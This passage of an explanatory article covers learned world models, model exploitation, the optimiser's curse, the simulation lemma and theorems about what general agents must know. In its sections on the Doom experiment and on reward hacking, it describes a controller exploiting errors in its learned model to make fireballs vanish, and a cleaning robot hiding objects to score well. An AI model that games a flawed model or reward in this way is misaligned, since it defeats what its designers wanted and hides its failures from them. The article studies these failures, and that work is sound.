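Christopher Grimm, André Barreto and colleagues had already developed a theory of which errors are harmless to a planner, and Wang and colleagues draw on it. In their theory, the value of a state is the total reward expected from then on. A planner can calculate the worth of an action from

immediate reward + γ × average value of the next state

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of ways to value states, if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every member of the two sets. A policy here is a rule that says which action to take in each situation.

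Suppose a door leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and each room is worth 10. A model in which the door always leads to the red room is wrong half the time, but it is value equivalent to the true environment because the door's average value is 10 in both. If a new task makes the red room worth 20 and leaves the blue room at 10, the true average is 15 and the model's is 20, so the two are no longer value equivalent.

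As the sets include more policies and valuations, fewer wrong models qualify. If the sets include every policy and valuation, only a model with the true probabilities qualifies, because the expected value of a valuation that assigns 1 to one state and 0 to all others is that state's probability.

Value equivalence is stricter than good decisions require. The half-rate model of the lake predicts half the true growth at 50 tons, so it is not value equivalent to the truth, but searching it still finds the best policy. A model may also be value equivalent for the policies its designers had in mind but not for others that a search will try.

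### The optimiser's curse

A search compares many options and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. Other things being equal, the model is likely to have overestimated that option's value.

Suppose ten investments are all worth 0. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. If the analyst chooses the investment with the highest estimate and believes that estimate, the investment will therefore be worth about 1.54 less than expected, on average.

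Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that it can occur even when the estimates are unbiased. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the option that is really best, and that second estimate is right on average. So the chosen estimate averages at least the true value of the best option, but the chosen option can't be worth more than that. Ben-Haim (2020) also derives this upward bias in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner's curse at auctions is similar, since the builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

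The expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of options, from about 2.0 for 30 options to 2.5 for 100 and 4.9 for a million. A planner with four possible moves compares 256 sequences if it looks four moves ahead and about a million if it looks ten moves ahead. The disappointment figures assume independent errors. They overstate the effect for this planner because sequences that begin with the same moves share some of their errors.

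The curse biases the estimate, but the choice may still be the best one available, as Andrew Gelman points out in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). In the ten-investment example, no other choice would have been better. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values were evenly spaced, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The table uses figures from Smith and Winkler (2007), a correction to their original paper, because the original figures understated the disappointment.

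| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When one option is clearly better than the rest, an error rarely changes which option is chosen, so both the disappointment and the risk of a bad choice are small.

The effect does more harm when some estimates are less accurate than others. Suppose the analyst knows that one investment is worth 1. The other nine are worth 0, but she has to estimate their values, with the same errors as before. The highest of the nine estimates will exceed 1 about 79% of the time, so if she takes the estimates at face value, she will usually reject the only investment worth having. She could avoid this by lowering each estimate in proportion to its uncertainty, and Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment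 of this kind.

Like the analyst in the second example, a model fitted to data is usually accurate in familiar conditions and unreliable elsewhere. A wide search will include many unfamiliar options, and the model's errors will make some of them look excellent. This can happen even without random error, as the overshoot from the straight line fitted to a parabola showed.

### An agent trained inside its own model

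*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known case of a program exploiting a learned model. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room in the video game Doom. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games is above 750.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. They trained one neural network to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Together these networks formed a world model, a learned predictor of how the environment will change, which could replace the game during training. They then trained a small controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model, by repeatedly generating variations of the controller and favouring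 those that survived longest. They then tested the controller in the real game.

In early experiments, the controller survived by exploiting errors in the model. In some games it moved so that the simulated monsters never fired, and when a fireball began to form, it could make the fireball disappear by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the predicting network's entire internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

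To make the model harder to exploit, they adjusted a setting called temperature, which controls how random its predictions are.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves scored 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the model and beat 820, the best score on a public leaderboard at the time. The extra randomness made the simulated game harder than the real one and made any trick that relied on one precise sequence of predictions unreliable. Too much randomness, however, made the simulation too hard to learn from.

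The results at the lowest temperature, 0.10, are weaker evidence of exploitation than they seem. The network kept predicting that the monsters would do nothing, so they failed to fire whatever the controller did. With no attacks to make the game difficult, almost any controller would have scored close to 2,100 without having to find a flaw in the model. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation because the controller had to move in particular ways to make them vanish.

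Someone who saw only the scores in the model would have chosen a temperature of 0.10, the worst setting in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by playing the real game. Their later paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), again reports that a higher temperature helps stop the controller from exploiting the model's imperfections.

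### When a model ranks two policies in the wrong order

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) defined this kind of failure mathematically in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. They consider an environment with a finite number of states and actions, where each action earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the expected total reward from following it, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ.

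Let J be the value in the real environment and J′ the value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but J′(π′) > J′(π)

Policy π is actually better than π′, but the model ranks π′ higher. Model exploitation occurs when a planner chooses the worse policy because of such an error.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that a model is always exploitable under three conditions:

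1. Policies differ in value, both in the environment and in the model.
2. The environment and the model do not rank all the policies identically.
3. The set of policies contains an open region, meaning that around some policy in the set, it is possible to adjust the probabilities of actions slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

The second condition does not by itself imply the conclusion, because the two rankings could differ only about ties. Two policies might have exactly the same value in the environment but different values in the model, which would not count as exploitation. The theorem shows that if the rankings differ at all, they put some pair of policies in opposite orders.

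The proof relies on a policy's value changing smoothly with its action probabilities. At any policy, the true value and the model's value each have a direction in which they rise fastest. If these directions differ, a small change to the policy can raise its value in the model while lowering its true value, so the model ranks the original and changed policies in the wrong order. If the directions are the same throughout the open region, smoothness implies that they are the same for all policies. The two rankings are then identical, which contradicts the second condition.

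Suppose that near some policy, the true value rises by 1 for each unit increase in either of two probabilities, p and q. The model's predicted value rises by 1 for p but by only 0.9 for q. Raising p by 0.095 and lowering q by 0.1 changes the true value by 0.095 − 0.1 = −0.005, but the predicted value by 0.095 − 0.09 = +0.005. A search using the model would therefore favor this change, though the harm it does is tiny.

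The theorem shows only that some pair of policies is misranked, which is a much weaker result than the paper's title suggests. The two policies may differ negligibly in value, and a planner may never compare them. Even if it does, the mistake may not affect its final choice, for example if it ranks a third policy above both. Bhamidipaty and colleagues think that small, rare misrankings are unlikely to raise serious safety concerns.

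The result also extends to the policies a planner is more likely to choose. It still holds when the set contains only policies whose value is close to the best, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Within a set of nearly optimal policies, though, no choice can fall short of the best value by more than the small margin that defines the set.

The third condition also excludes some ordinary cases. A planner that compares a fixed list of 256 sequences of moves does not search an open region, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues do not settle when a finite set of policies allows a different model that misranks none of them. The theorem also does not apply to models whose errors leave the ranking unchanged, such as the gridworld models with noise only on the distractions.

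### Model exploitation and reward hacking

Bhamidipaty and colleagues based their definition on Joar Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of reward hacking. In reward hacking, the predictions may be perfect, but the reward does not match what the designer wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter and so might hide objects in the wrong cupboards. The robot would correctly predict how the room would look, but its owner wanted more than tidiness. The Doom controller, by contrast, was correctly rewarded for surviving but mispredicted which movements would keep it alive.

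Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. They proved that any two reward functions are hackable when the set of policies contains an open region, unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Their proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of rewards. It doesn't carry over to errors in the model, because a change to one transition probability affects how often the agent reaches every later state. The smoothness argument covers errors in both the rewards and the model, so it also gives a new proof of the result about rewards.

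For any two policies that a wrong model misranks, there is a wrong reward function that would misrank them in the real environment, but some errors in the reward function cause misrankings that no wrong model could. Suppose the true reward is 1 for pressing a green button and the mistaken reward is 1 for pressing a red one, whatever state the agent is in. The mistaken reward ranks "always press red" above "always press green", but no error about what happens after a press could produce that ranking, because the true reward does not depend on the state.

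In practice, the two problems require different checks. People can detect model exploitation by testing in the real environment and comparing the predicted score with the actual one, as Ha and Schmidhuber did. The cleaning robot would pass that test because it would earn exactly the reward it expected, so someone would have to look in the cupboards to find the problem.

### The simulation lemma

Designers of planners usually care more about how large a misranking can be than about whether one exists. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh gave a limit on its size in 2002, called the simulation lemma, and Sam Lobel and Ronald Parr found the lemma's tightest form in 2024.

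The limit depends on two quantities. The transition error, δ, is the largest difference between the model's probability and the true one for any event at the next step, in the worst state and for the worst action. The effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), roughly how many steps ahead a planner's choices take into account. With γ = 0.9 it is 10, and with γ = 0.99 it is 100. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the most any policy can earn is h, and the lemma states that the model's value for any policy differs from the true value by at most

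B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

This comes from comparing two runs of the same policy, one in the environment and one in the model. At each step, the runs can stay together with probability at least 1 − δ. In the worst case, both earn 1 at every step until they separate, after which one continues to earn 1 and the other earns nothing. The discounted total averages h/(1 + (h − 1)δ) for the run that stops earning and is h for the other.

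When δ is small, B is close to h²δ. One factor of h appears because a longer plan has more steps at which the runs can separate, and the other because a separation causes a larger loss when more of the future counts.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example that reaches the limit exactly. Suppose a machine pays £1 a minute until it breaks, and someone has to press one of two buttons every minute. The green button is safe, and the red one has a 1% chance of breaking the machine for good. The model has the buttons the wrong way round, so its transition error is only 0.01, but a planner that uses it will press red at each of the following horizons. With an effective horizon of 11 minutes, always pressing green is worth £11 and always pressing red £10. With a horizon of 100 minutes, the values are £100 and about £50, and with 1,000 minutes, they are £1,000 and about £91.

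Someone testing the model one step at a time could easily miss the error, because it takes about 300 presses of the red button to have a 95% chance of seeing the machine break.

### How far ahead it is safe to plan

The lemma also shows how far ahead a planner can look before serious misrankings become possible. Bhamidipaty and colleagues choose a tolerance, ε, and count a misranking only if the difference in value is greater than ε both in the environment and in the model. For that to happen, the two values that the model assigns must together be wrong by more than 2ε, so it is impossible if B is no larger than ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

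H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of 1, the maximum reward for a single step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. Cutting the transition error from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore lengthens the allowable effective horizon only about ninefold, from 11 steps to 101.

The horizon grows this slowly with model accuracy partly because the tolerance stays at 1 while the total reward grows. A loss of 1 is 9% of the maximum total over 11 steps, but only 1% over 101. If the designer instead accepts misrankings that lose up to a tenth of the maximum total, the lemma gives a horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ).

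| Transition error | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of a tenth of the maximum total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

By this relative standard, a hundredfold gain in accuracy allows a horizon about 92 times as long. The absolute standard is better when a loss of a given size is equally bad no matter how much the agent earns in total, as with deaths or broken machines.

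Under the guarantee, a misranking counts only if both differences exceed the tolerance, so the planner may still choose a policy that ranks slightly higher in the model but is worse in reality by more than ε. The lemma limits that loss to 2ε.

Wang and colleagues found the same dependence on plan length in their gridworld. They kept the model fixed and had the planner look one, two or four moves ahead. Errors on the numbers that matter did more damage the further ahead the planner looked, while errors on the distractions did none at any depth. Shortening the horizon is a common defence against a wrong model, but it gives up good plans whose benefits come only after many steps.

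The safe horizon is a worst-case guarantee, so a planner that exceeds it will not necessarily fail. The transition error treats all details of the next state alike, so a model that is always wrong about one irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a wall, has a transition error of 1. With a tolerance of 1, its safe horizon is two steps, yet it may be perfect for planning. The Doom model could not get the number of monsters right, but the controller trained in it at a temperature of 1.15 survived for more than a thousand steps on average.

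The formula is most useful when someone can show that the transition error is small for every state and action, as an engineer might for a simple machine. This is much harder for a learned model, because the formula uses the largest error across all states and actions, and that error may occur in states missing from the data. A search can still lead the agent to those states if the model predicts high rewards there.

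## What learned world models in AI capture and miss

A learned model may predict its training data well because it has learned the rules of its environment or because it has learned regularities that hold only in those data. The difference matters little while an agent stays in familiar conditions, but an agent that plans often leaves them. Researchers have therefore devised tests to distinguish these cases. They have also tried to prove what an agent must have learned about its environment to succeed in it.

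### Explicit and implicit world models

The term "world model" covers several kinds of system. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes models that predict what an agent will observe, such as the next frames of a video, from latent-space models, which predict a compressed representation of it. World-action models jointly learn to predict the future and choose actions. Some models learn only by watching how scenes change, whereas action-conditioned models learn how the world responds to the agent's actions. A planner needs an action-conditioned model because it must compare the results of different actions.

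*World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known examples. The Dreamer agents learn their behaviour inside a latent-space model, much as the Doom controller did, but a single algorithm works across many tasks. Google DeepMind's MuZero became superhuman at several games without being given the rules. Meta's V-JEPA 2 helps robots plan, Google DeepMind's Genie generates interactive environments, and Nvidia's Cosmos simulates the physical world for machines that act in it.

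All of these are explicit world models, so a person can obtain a prediction and compare it with what happens. What counts as an error depends on the system. A video generator that makes a ball fall upwards is wrong. But MuZero's model predicts only the quantities needed for planning, not what the board will look like, so leaving out a detail that doesn't affect the value of a move is not an error.

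Zhu explains why a language model might contain an implicit world model even though it has no separate part built to predict the world. Training text is full of situations, actions and consequences, so a network that learns to continue a sentence about someone dropping a glass is learning something about what happens to dropped glasses.

Good continuations alone would be weak evidence that a network has learned a world model, but researchers have also looked inside networks. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describe a 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues with a network that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello. The network represented the board in its internal activity. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in the training data.

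Representing the current state is a weaker ability than predicting how actions will change it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "world model" for the second ability, and this section mostly does the same. Agents built from language models usually have parts of both abilities. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), these parts are spread across the prompts, the network's weights, databases, tools and control code, which makes them hard to inspect and update.

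### An agent smaller than its world

Suppose a sequence repeats 0, 0, 1 forever, and an agent can remember only the last digit. After a 1, it correctly predicts a 0. After a 0, the next digit is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the agent can do no better than give each a 50% chance. It therefore treats a regular sequence as partly random. After any 0, it also gives a 25% chance to two more zeros, which never occur. More data would not help, because the agent cannot remember enough to represent the true pattern.

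In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, so it can neither perceive the whole state nor store the right action for every situation. They doubt that faster computers will change this, partly because the world also contains other agents, whose computers are getting faster too.

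Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant reached a similar conclusion in *Embedded Agency* (2019) from the fact that an agent is part of the world it has to model. A complete model would have to include the agent and the model itself, so a small part of the world would have to hold as much detail as the whole. They point out that the usual guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, but an embedded agent generally has no hypothesis that detailed.

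An agent is forced to use a wrong model only if the world has more structure than the agent can store, or more than it can compute in time. A large world does not necessarily have that much structure. A single number correctly describes the chances in a trillion tosses of a fair coin, and a few equations describe the motion of the planets. It seems safe to assume that the world has too much structure wherever other people are involved, since their behaviour may depend on what they expect the agent to do, but a chess program or a thermostat may never face the problem.

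When the agent does have to simplify, the best simplification depends on where it is, just as the best straight line depended on where the researcher sampled. Javed and Sutton therefore favour agents that keep learning while they act, so they can replace an old approximation with one that fits their current surroundings better.

### The world as its own best model

Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent could avoid the problem by having no model, because the world is its own best model. A robot that looks again whenever it needs to know something never works from an outdated map. Brooks built robots from layers of simple reactions, such as turning away from obstacles, and these robots relied on feedback, like the operator at the valve.

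Richens and colleagues think later work has largely supported Brooks, since agents trained without an explicit model now handle a wide range of tasks. They also cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models anyway. Whether an agent has to learn one becomes a mathematical question once we specify what the agent must be able to do.

Richens and Everitt answered it for an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, in an environment where some variables cause others. They assume the following:

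1. The decision affects the agent's score directly, but not by changing the environment.
2. Some change in the environment would change the best decision.
3. The agent makes the best decision after every local intervention and every random mixture of local interventions, when it knows which one has occurred.

A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's best decisions determine the full causal model of everything that influences its score, including which variables cause which and with what probabilities. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a variable happens to have no effect on the expected score. If the decisions are only close to the best, the recovered model is approximate and may miss weak causal links.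 For small shortfalls, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a woman earns a point if she takes an umbrella and it rains, or leaves it at home and it stays dry. An experimenter makes it rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p, and she should take the umbrella once this exceeds one-half. If she starts taking it when q passes 0.375, then p must be 0.2. Now suppose the experimenter also forces the air pressure down, and she starts taking the umbrella when q passes one-sixth. The chance of rain at low pressure must then be 0.4. Forcing down the needle of a barometer would not change her switching point, so her choices distinguish a cause of rain from a sign of it.

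The third assumption arguably contains much of the conclusion, since nobody could respond correctly to every possible change in the weather without knowing how the weather works. Richens and Everitt reply, in effect, that the result is still surprising because decisions about a single score reveal how variables the agent never sees affect one another. This holds mathematically, but real agents cope with only some changes, and Richens and Everitt expect such agents' decisions to reveal only part of the causal model.

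The first assumption excludes planning, where actions are meant to change the environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites an extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) to sequences of decisions that do change it.

### What a general agent's choices reveal

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns planning directly. Its assumptions are as follows:

1. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
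2. The agent sees the complete state and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal.
3. For every goal made up of at most n stages, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

The number of stages is the goal's depth. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then estimate every transition probability p with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

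Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. An observer gives an agent a goal that it can meet in one of two ways. Either the door opens at most k times in 100 presses, or it opens more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes, and a competent agent chooses the likelier one. If it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 19, and "at most k" from 20 upwards, the observer can infer that the door opens on about 20% of presses.

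The table gives the largest possible error for an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best one.

| Depth of goals | Error when p = 0.2 | Error when p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.019 | 0.0047 |
| 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.0015 |

An observer can learn little about rare events from the agent's choices. For an event with a probability of 1%, the possible error is larger than the probability until the goals are more than about 220 stages deep, so with shallower goals the agent may be treating the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited horizons need not learn unlikely transitions. The first assumption also rules out permanent damage, since the agent must always be able to get back to where it was. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the machine that a red button could break for good.

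Richens and colleagues' theorem that agents need a world model doesn't cover Brooks's robots either, because it applies only to agents whose goals have several stages. The paper also proves that if an agent pursues only goals it can reach with its next action, an observer can learn nothing definite about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They acknowledge, though, that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses a model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem just as well. The result is still much stronger than the good regulator theorem, because it gives the observer actual predictions about what each action will do.

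### Objections and extensions

The third assumption, uniform competence, is the least realistic. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent that always responds the same way to the same current state and goal cannot satisfy this assumption at every depth. For any tolerated failure rate below 100%, the agent does worse on some deep enough goal. This can happen because small shortfalls multiply. An agent that completes each stage 99% as often as the best agent will complete 100 stages in a row only 37% as often, and 500 stages less than 1% as often.

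This does not refute the theorem, which needs competence only up to a fixed depth, and it leaves out agents that remember their history. But Lu and colleagues make a good case that real agents will be skilled at some goals and poor at others, so an observer can recover at most pieces of a model. Their own method estimates one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. For p = 0.2, a depth of 101 and the same 90% success rate, it limits the error to 0.026 instead of 0.06. However, the algorithm certifies a transition by checking that its true probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices, so someone must already know that probability.

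An experiment by Richens and colleagues suggests that an agent may not need to be competent at every goal for an accurate world model to be recovered from its choices. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, however much training it had, so the theorem didn't guarantee that the recovered model would be accurate. The model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank with the depth of the goals at about the rate in the formula.

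*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a result for this more realistic case, in which the agent does well on average and may choose its actions partly at random. If the agent falls short of the best possible success rate by an average of 5%, for example, the limit on the average error never drops below 0.05, however deep the goals are. The paper also stresses that an agent needs to make only the distinctions that its tasks test. If no goal depends on the colour of a wall, no theorem of this type can show that the agent knows the colour.

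Even perfect transition probabilities are not enough to answer some questions about what would have happened under a different action. Suppose that each of two medicines cures half of all patients, and that a patient took the first and recovered. The second would certainly have cured her too if both medicines work on the same people, but not if they work on opposite halves. The transition probabilities are identical in the two cases, so Nayebi concludes that such counterfactuals need a more detailed causal model.

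The 2025 theorem also assumed that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption, along with the requirement that the agent never acts at random, provided that δ is below one-half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing. The result applies even to an agent that cannot distinguish any state from any other. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, which the agent may reach without realising it. To succeed, it only has to make the right first choice and then wander at random. The theorem would fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes, because the agent could then be optimal without knowing the underlying world. It might also fail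 if the agent were penalised for taking too long.

These theorems support the conclusion that an agent that reliably achieves many different multi-stage goals must know a good deal about how its actions change the world, however its designers trained it. This is less than the phrase "contains a world model" suggests. With an error of 0.06 in a transition probability and a tolerance of 1, the simulation lemma would guarantee plans made with such a model over an effective horizon of only about five steps.

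### Taxi routes and planets

The theorems do not show whether a particular network has learned a good model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised tests for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, without a map. The next turn the networks proposed was legal almost 100% of the time.

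Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks had learned the street plan. Two routes that lead to the same intersection should allow the same onward journeys to a given destination. A network trained on the shortest routes allowed the same journeys in only about a tenth of cases. When two routes led to different intersections, the network identified only about a fifth of the onward journeys possible from one but not the other. The street map that best fitted its directions included roads that could not be built, some of them passing over other streets.

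These faults showed up only when a car had to leave its route. Unexpected detours at just 1% of turns cut the share of journeys the network completed from nearly all to about two-thirds. Networks trained on random walks through the city did far better on both the tests and the detours. Efficient drivers keep to a limited set of streets, so their journeys leave out much of what is needed to recover from a wrong turn.

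*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with orbits. A transformer learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it a little more to report the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best fit its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The formula they recovered was nonsensical, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

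The network was adequate for forecasting more planets of the same kind, and arguably it did not need the force to do so. A single planet follows an ellipse around its star, and anyone who knows which ellipse can predict the planet's position without knowing the force, as astronomers did before Newton. The network's failure matters to someone who hopes that a network trained on one task has learned principles that carry over to another, such as steering a spacecraft between those planets.

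### Falling balls and strong storms

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) asked in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* whether video generators learn physical laws. They used simple simulated videos in which balls moved at a constant speed, collided or flew through the air, so that they could measure every speed exactly. The generated motion was nearly perfect when the balls' sizes and speeds were within the range of the training videos. Outside that range, the errors were many times larger, and neither bigger networks nor more videos from the training range helped.

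The mistakes suggested that the networks were copying the most similar training example. If a range of speeds was missing from the training videos, a ball that started at one of those speeds drifted towards a speed the network had seen. Another network, trained on videos of red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square. Colour mattered more than shape in determining which example this network copied.

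Training on more varied scenes improved results for new combinations of familiar objects, although simply adding more videos had not. When Kang and colleagues increased the number of scene types in the training videos from six to sixty, the share of implausible results fell from about two-thirds to a tenth.

Commercial video generators are trained on far richer material, and Motamed and colleagues (2025) tested several in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed real events involving solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets, gave the generators the beginning of each recording, and compared their continuations with the rest. How realistic a video looked had little to do with whether the right thing happened in it. The best generator scored less than a third of what a second recording of the same event would. These were the systems of early 2025, so the score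 is weak evidence about current ones, but the finding that realism is a poor sign of correctness may hold for longer.

A similar problem has practical consequences for weather forecasting. Learned models now rival physics-based ones on most standard measures and run much faster. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of the learned model FourCastNet on weather records from 1979 to 2015. One version learned from all the data, and another from the data with every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above removed. They then tested both on Category 5 storms, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

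The two versions forecast the world's weather about equally well, so comparing only their average accuracy would have given no reason to prefer either. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast a Category 5 storm. It predicted a much weaker one, which would have given coastal towns false reassurance.

In the same study, Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones in just one ocean basin from the training data. The model could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned about them from other basins. But it had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones, so more data from other oceans will not help it forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

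### Planning with a world-action model

In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) traced how prediction errors affect actions, using a small world-action model and a simulated task. The program has to push a T-shaped block onto a target, and its score is the largest share of the target that the block covers during an attempt. To plan, it compares 256 possible sequences of 12 actions, takes the first action of the sequence with the best predicted result, and then plans again.

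Pandya compared models trained on 164 demonstrations alone with models also trained on variations of them. He made the variations by returning to points in the demonstrations, changing the actions at random, and recording what the simulator did. Both kinds of model predicted the results of the demonstrators' own actions about equally well. But after ten random actions, the models trained on demonstrations alone predicted the block's position with an average error of 14.8 pixels, compared with 7.1 for the others. On average, the demonstration-only models' predictions were slightly worse than assuming that the program had done nothing.

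The table shows the average score with and without planning.

| Training data | Acting without planning | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 72.1% | 43.8% |
| Demonstrations and variations | 71.4% | 78.4% |

With the narrower data, the program would have done better without planning. Planning made it evaluate actions that no demonstrator had taken, and its estimates for them were poor. The variations corrected much of this, but the program still overestimated the plans it chose, predicting 10.9 pixels of progress on average and achieving 1.2. Some overestimation is normal when a planner picks the best of 256 estimates, but a gap this large also requires large errors in the estimates.

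To locate the errors, Pandya replaced one part of the planner at a time with the simulator, which is always accurate for this task. Using the simulator to evaluate plans raised the score by 12.2 percentage points. Using it only to supply the predicted states from which plans were proposed produced no detectable gain. The program was therefore already generating good plans but not reliably selecting them.

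It is less clear that planning was better than imitation. Programs that imitated the demonstrations scored 78.3%, almost the same as the best planner. After Pandya tuned the imitation method, the planner led by 2.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A more advanced imitation method completed the task more often than the planner. The study is also small. The program received the block's exact position, but a real robot would have to work it out from a camera and could not be returned to an earlier moment to try a different action.

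### Would more data and experience remove these faults?

One could still argue that these faults are temporary. Most of the networks learned from scratch on deliberately narrow data, and broader data helped in every case where researchers tried it: random routes through Manhattan, more types of scene, cyclones from other oceans and varied pushes of the block. An agent in the world collects such data as it acts, and it can observe again after every step.

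Many errors may also never affect whether an agent succeeds. Lu and colleagues point out that success in realistic web tasks often depends on a single step, such as logging in, choosing the right version of a product or submitting a checkout form. An agent can succeed with a model that is completely wrong about everything the agent does not rely on, and that model would be good by the standard of adequacy for purpose.

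Some problems hardly need a learned model of the world. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that people who say reasoning requires a world model confuse the information a system has with the computation it performs. A system can reason well about mathematics, logic and puzzles without any experience of physical objects, because these subjects have explicit rules. Those rules are also a complete and correct model that someone can write down, so impressive results in these subjects are weak evidence about how a system will perform where nobody knows the rules.

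Experiments on the physical world only partly support the optimists. Kang and colleagues found that larger networks and more of the same data did not help outside the range of the training data, so improvement there has to come from more varied data. Such data are easy to get for street plans and bouncing balls, but hard or impossible to get for events that are rare, dangerous or unprecedented, and an agent cannot learn from a mistake it does not survive. The theorems do not fill this gap, because they imply little about unlikely events and exclude irreversible ones.

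Success at a task is good evidence of an accurate world model only if the test includes the hard cases. The Manhattan network would have delivered nearly all its passengers until a road closed. The weather model trained without strong cyclones would have had a good record in any season without one.

There is much less evidence about the largest current systems. The most informative experiments here, with cyclones and with balls, required researchers to control what was left out of the network's training data. Outside researchers cannot do that with a commercial system whose training data are secret and enormous. If such a system correctly predicts an unusual event, they often cannot tell whether it generalized from different cases or was trained on similar ones.

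## AI safety methods that assume a correct model

Nobody can test an AI system in every situation it may encounter, so some researchers look for methods with guarantees. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do, and its conclusions are reliable if its model of human choice is right. Guaranteed safe AI aims to prove that a system will not cause unacceptable harm, and the proof holds if its model of the world is right. Since neither model will be exactly right, each method's usefulness depends on how much model error it can tolerate.

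### Reading preferences from behaviour

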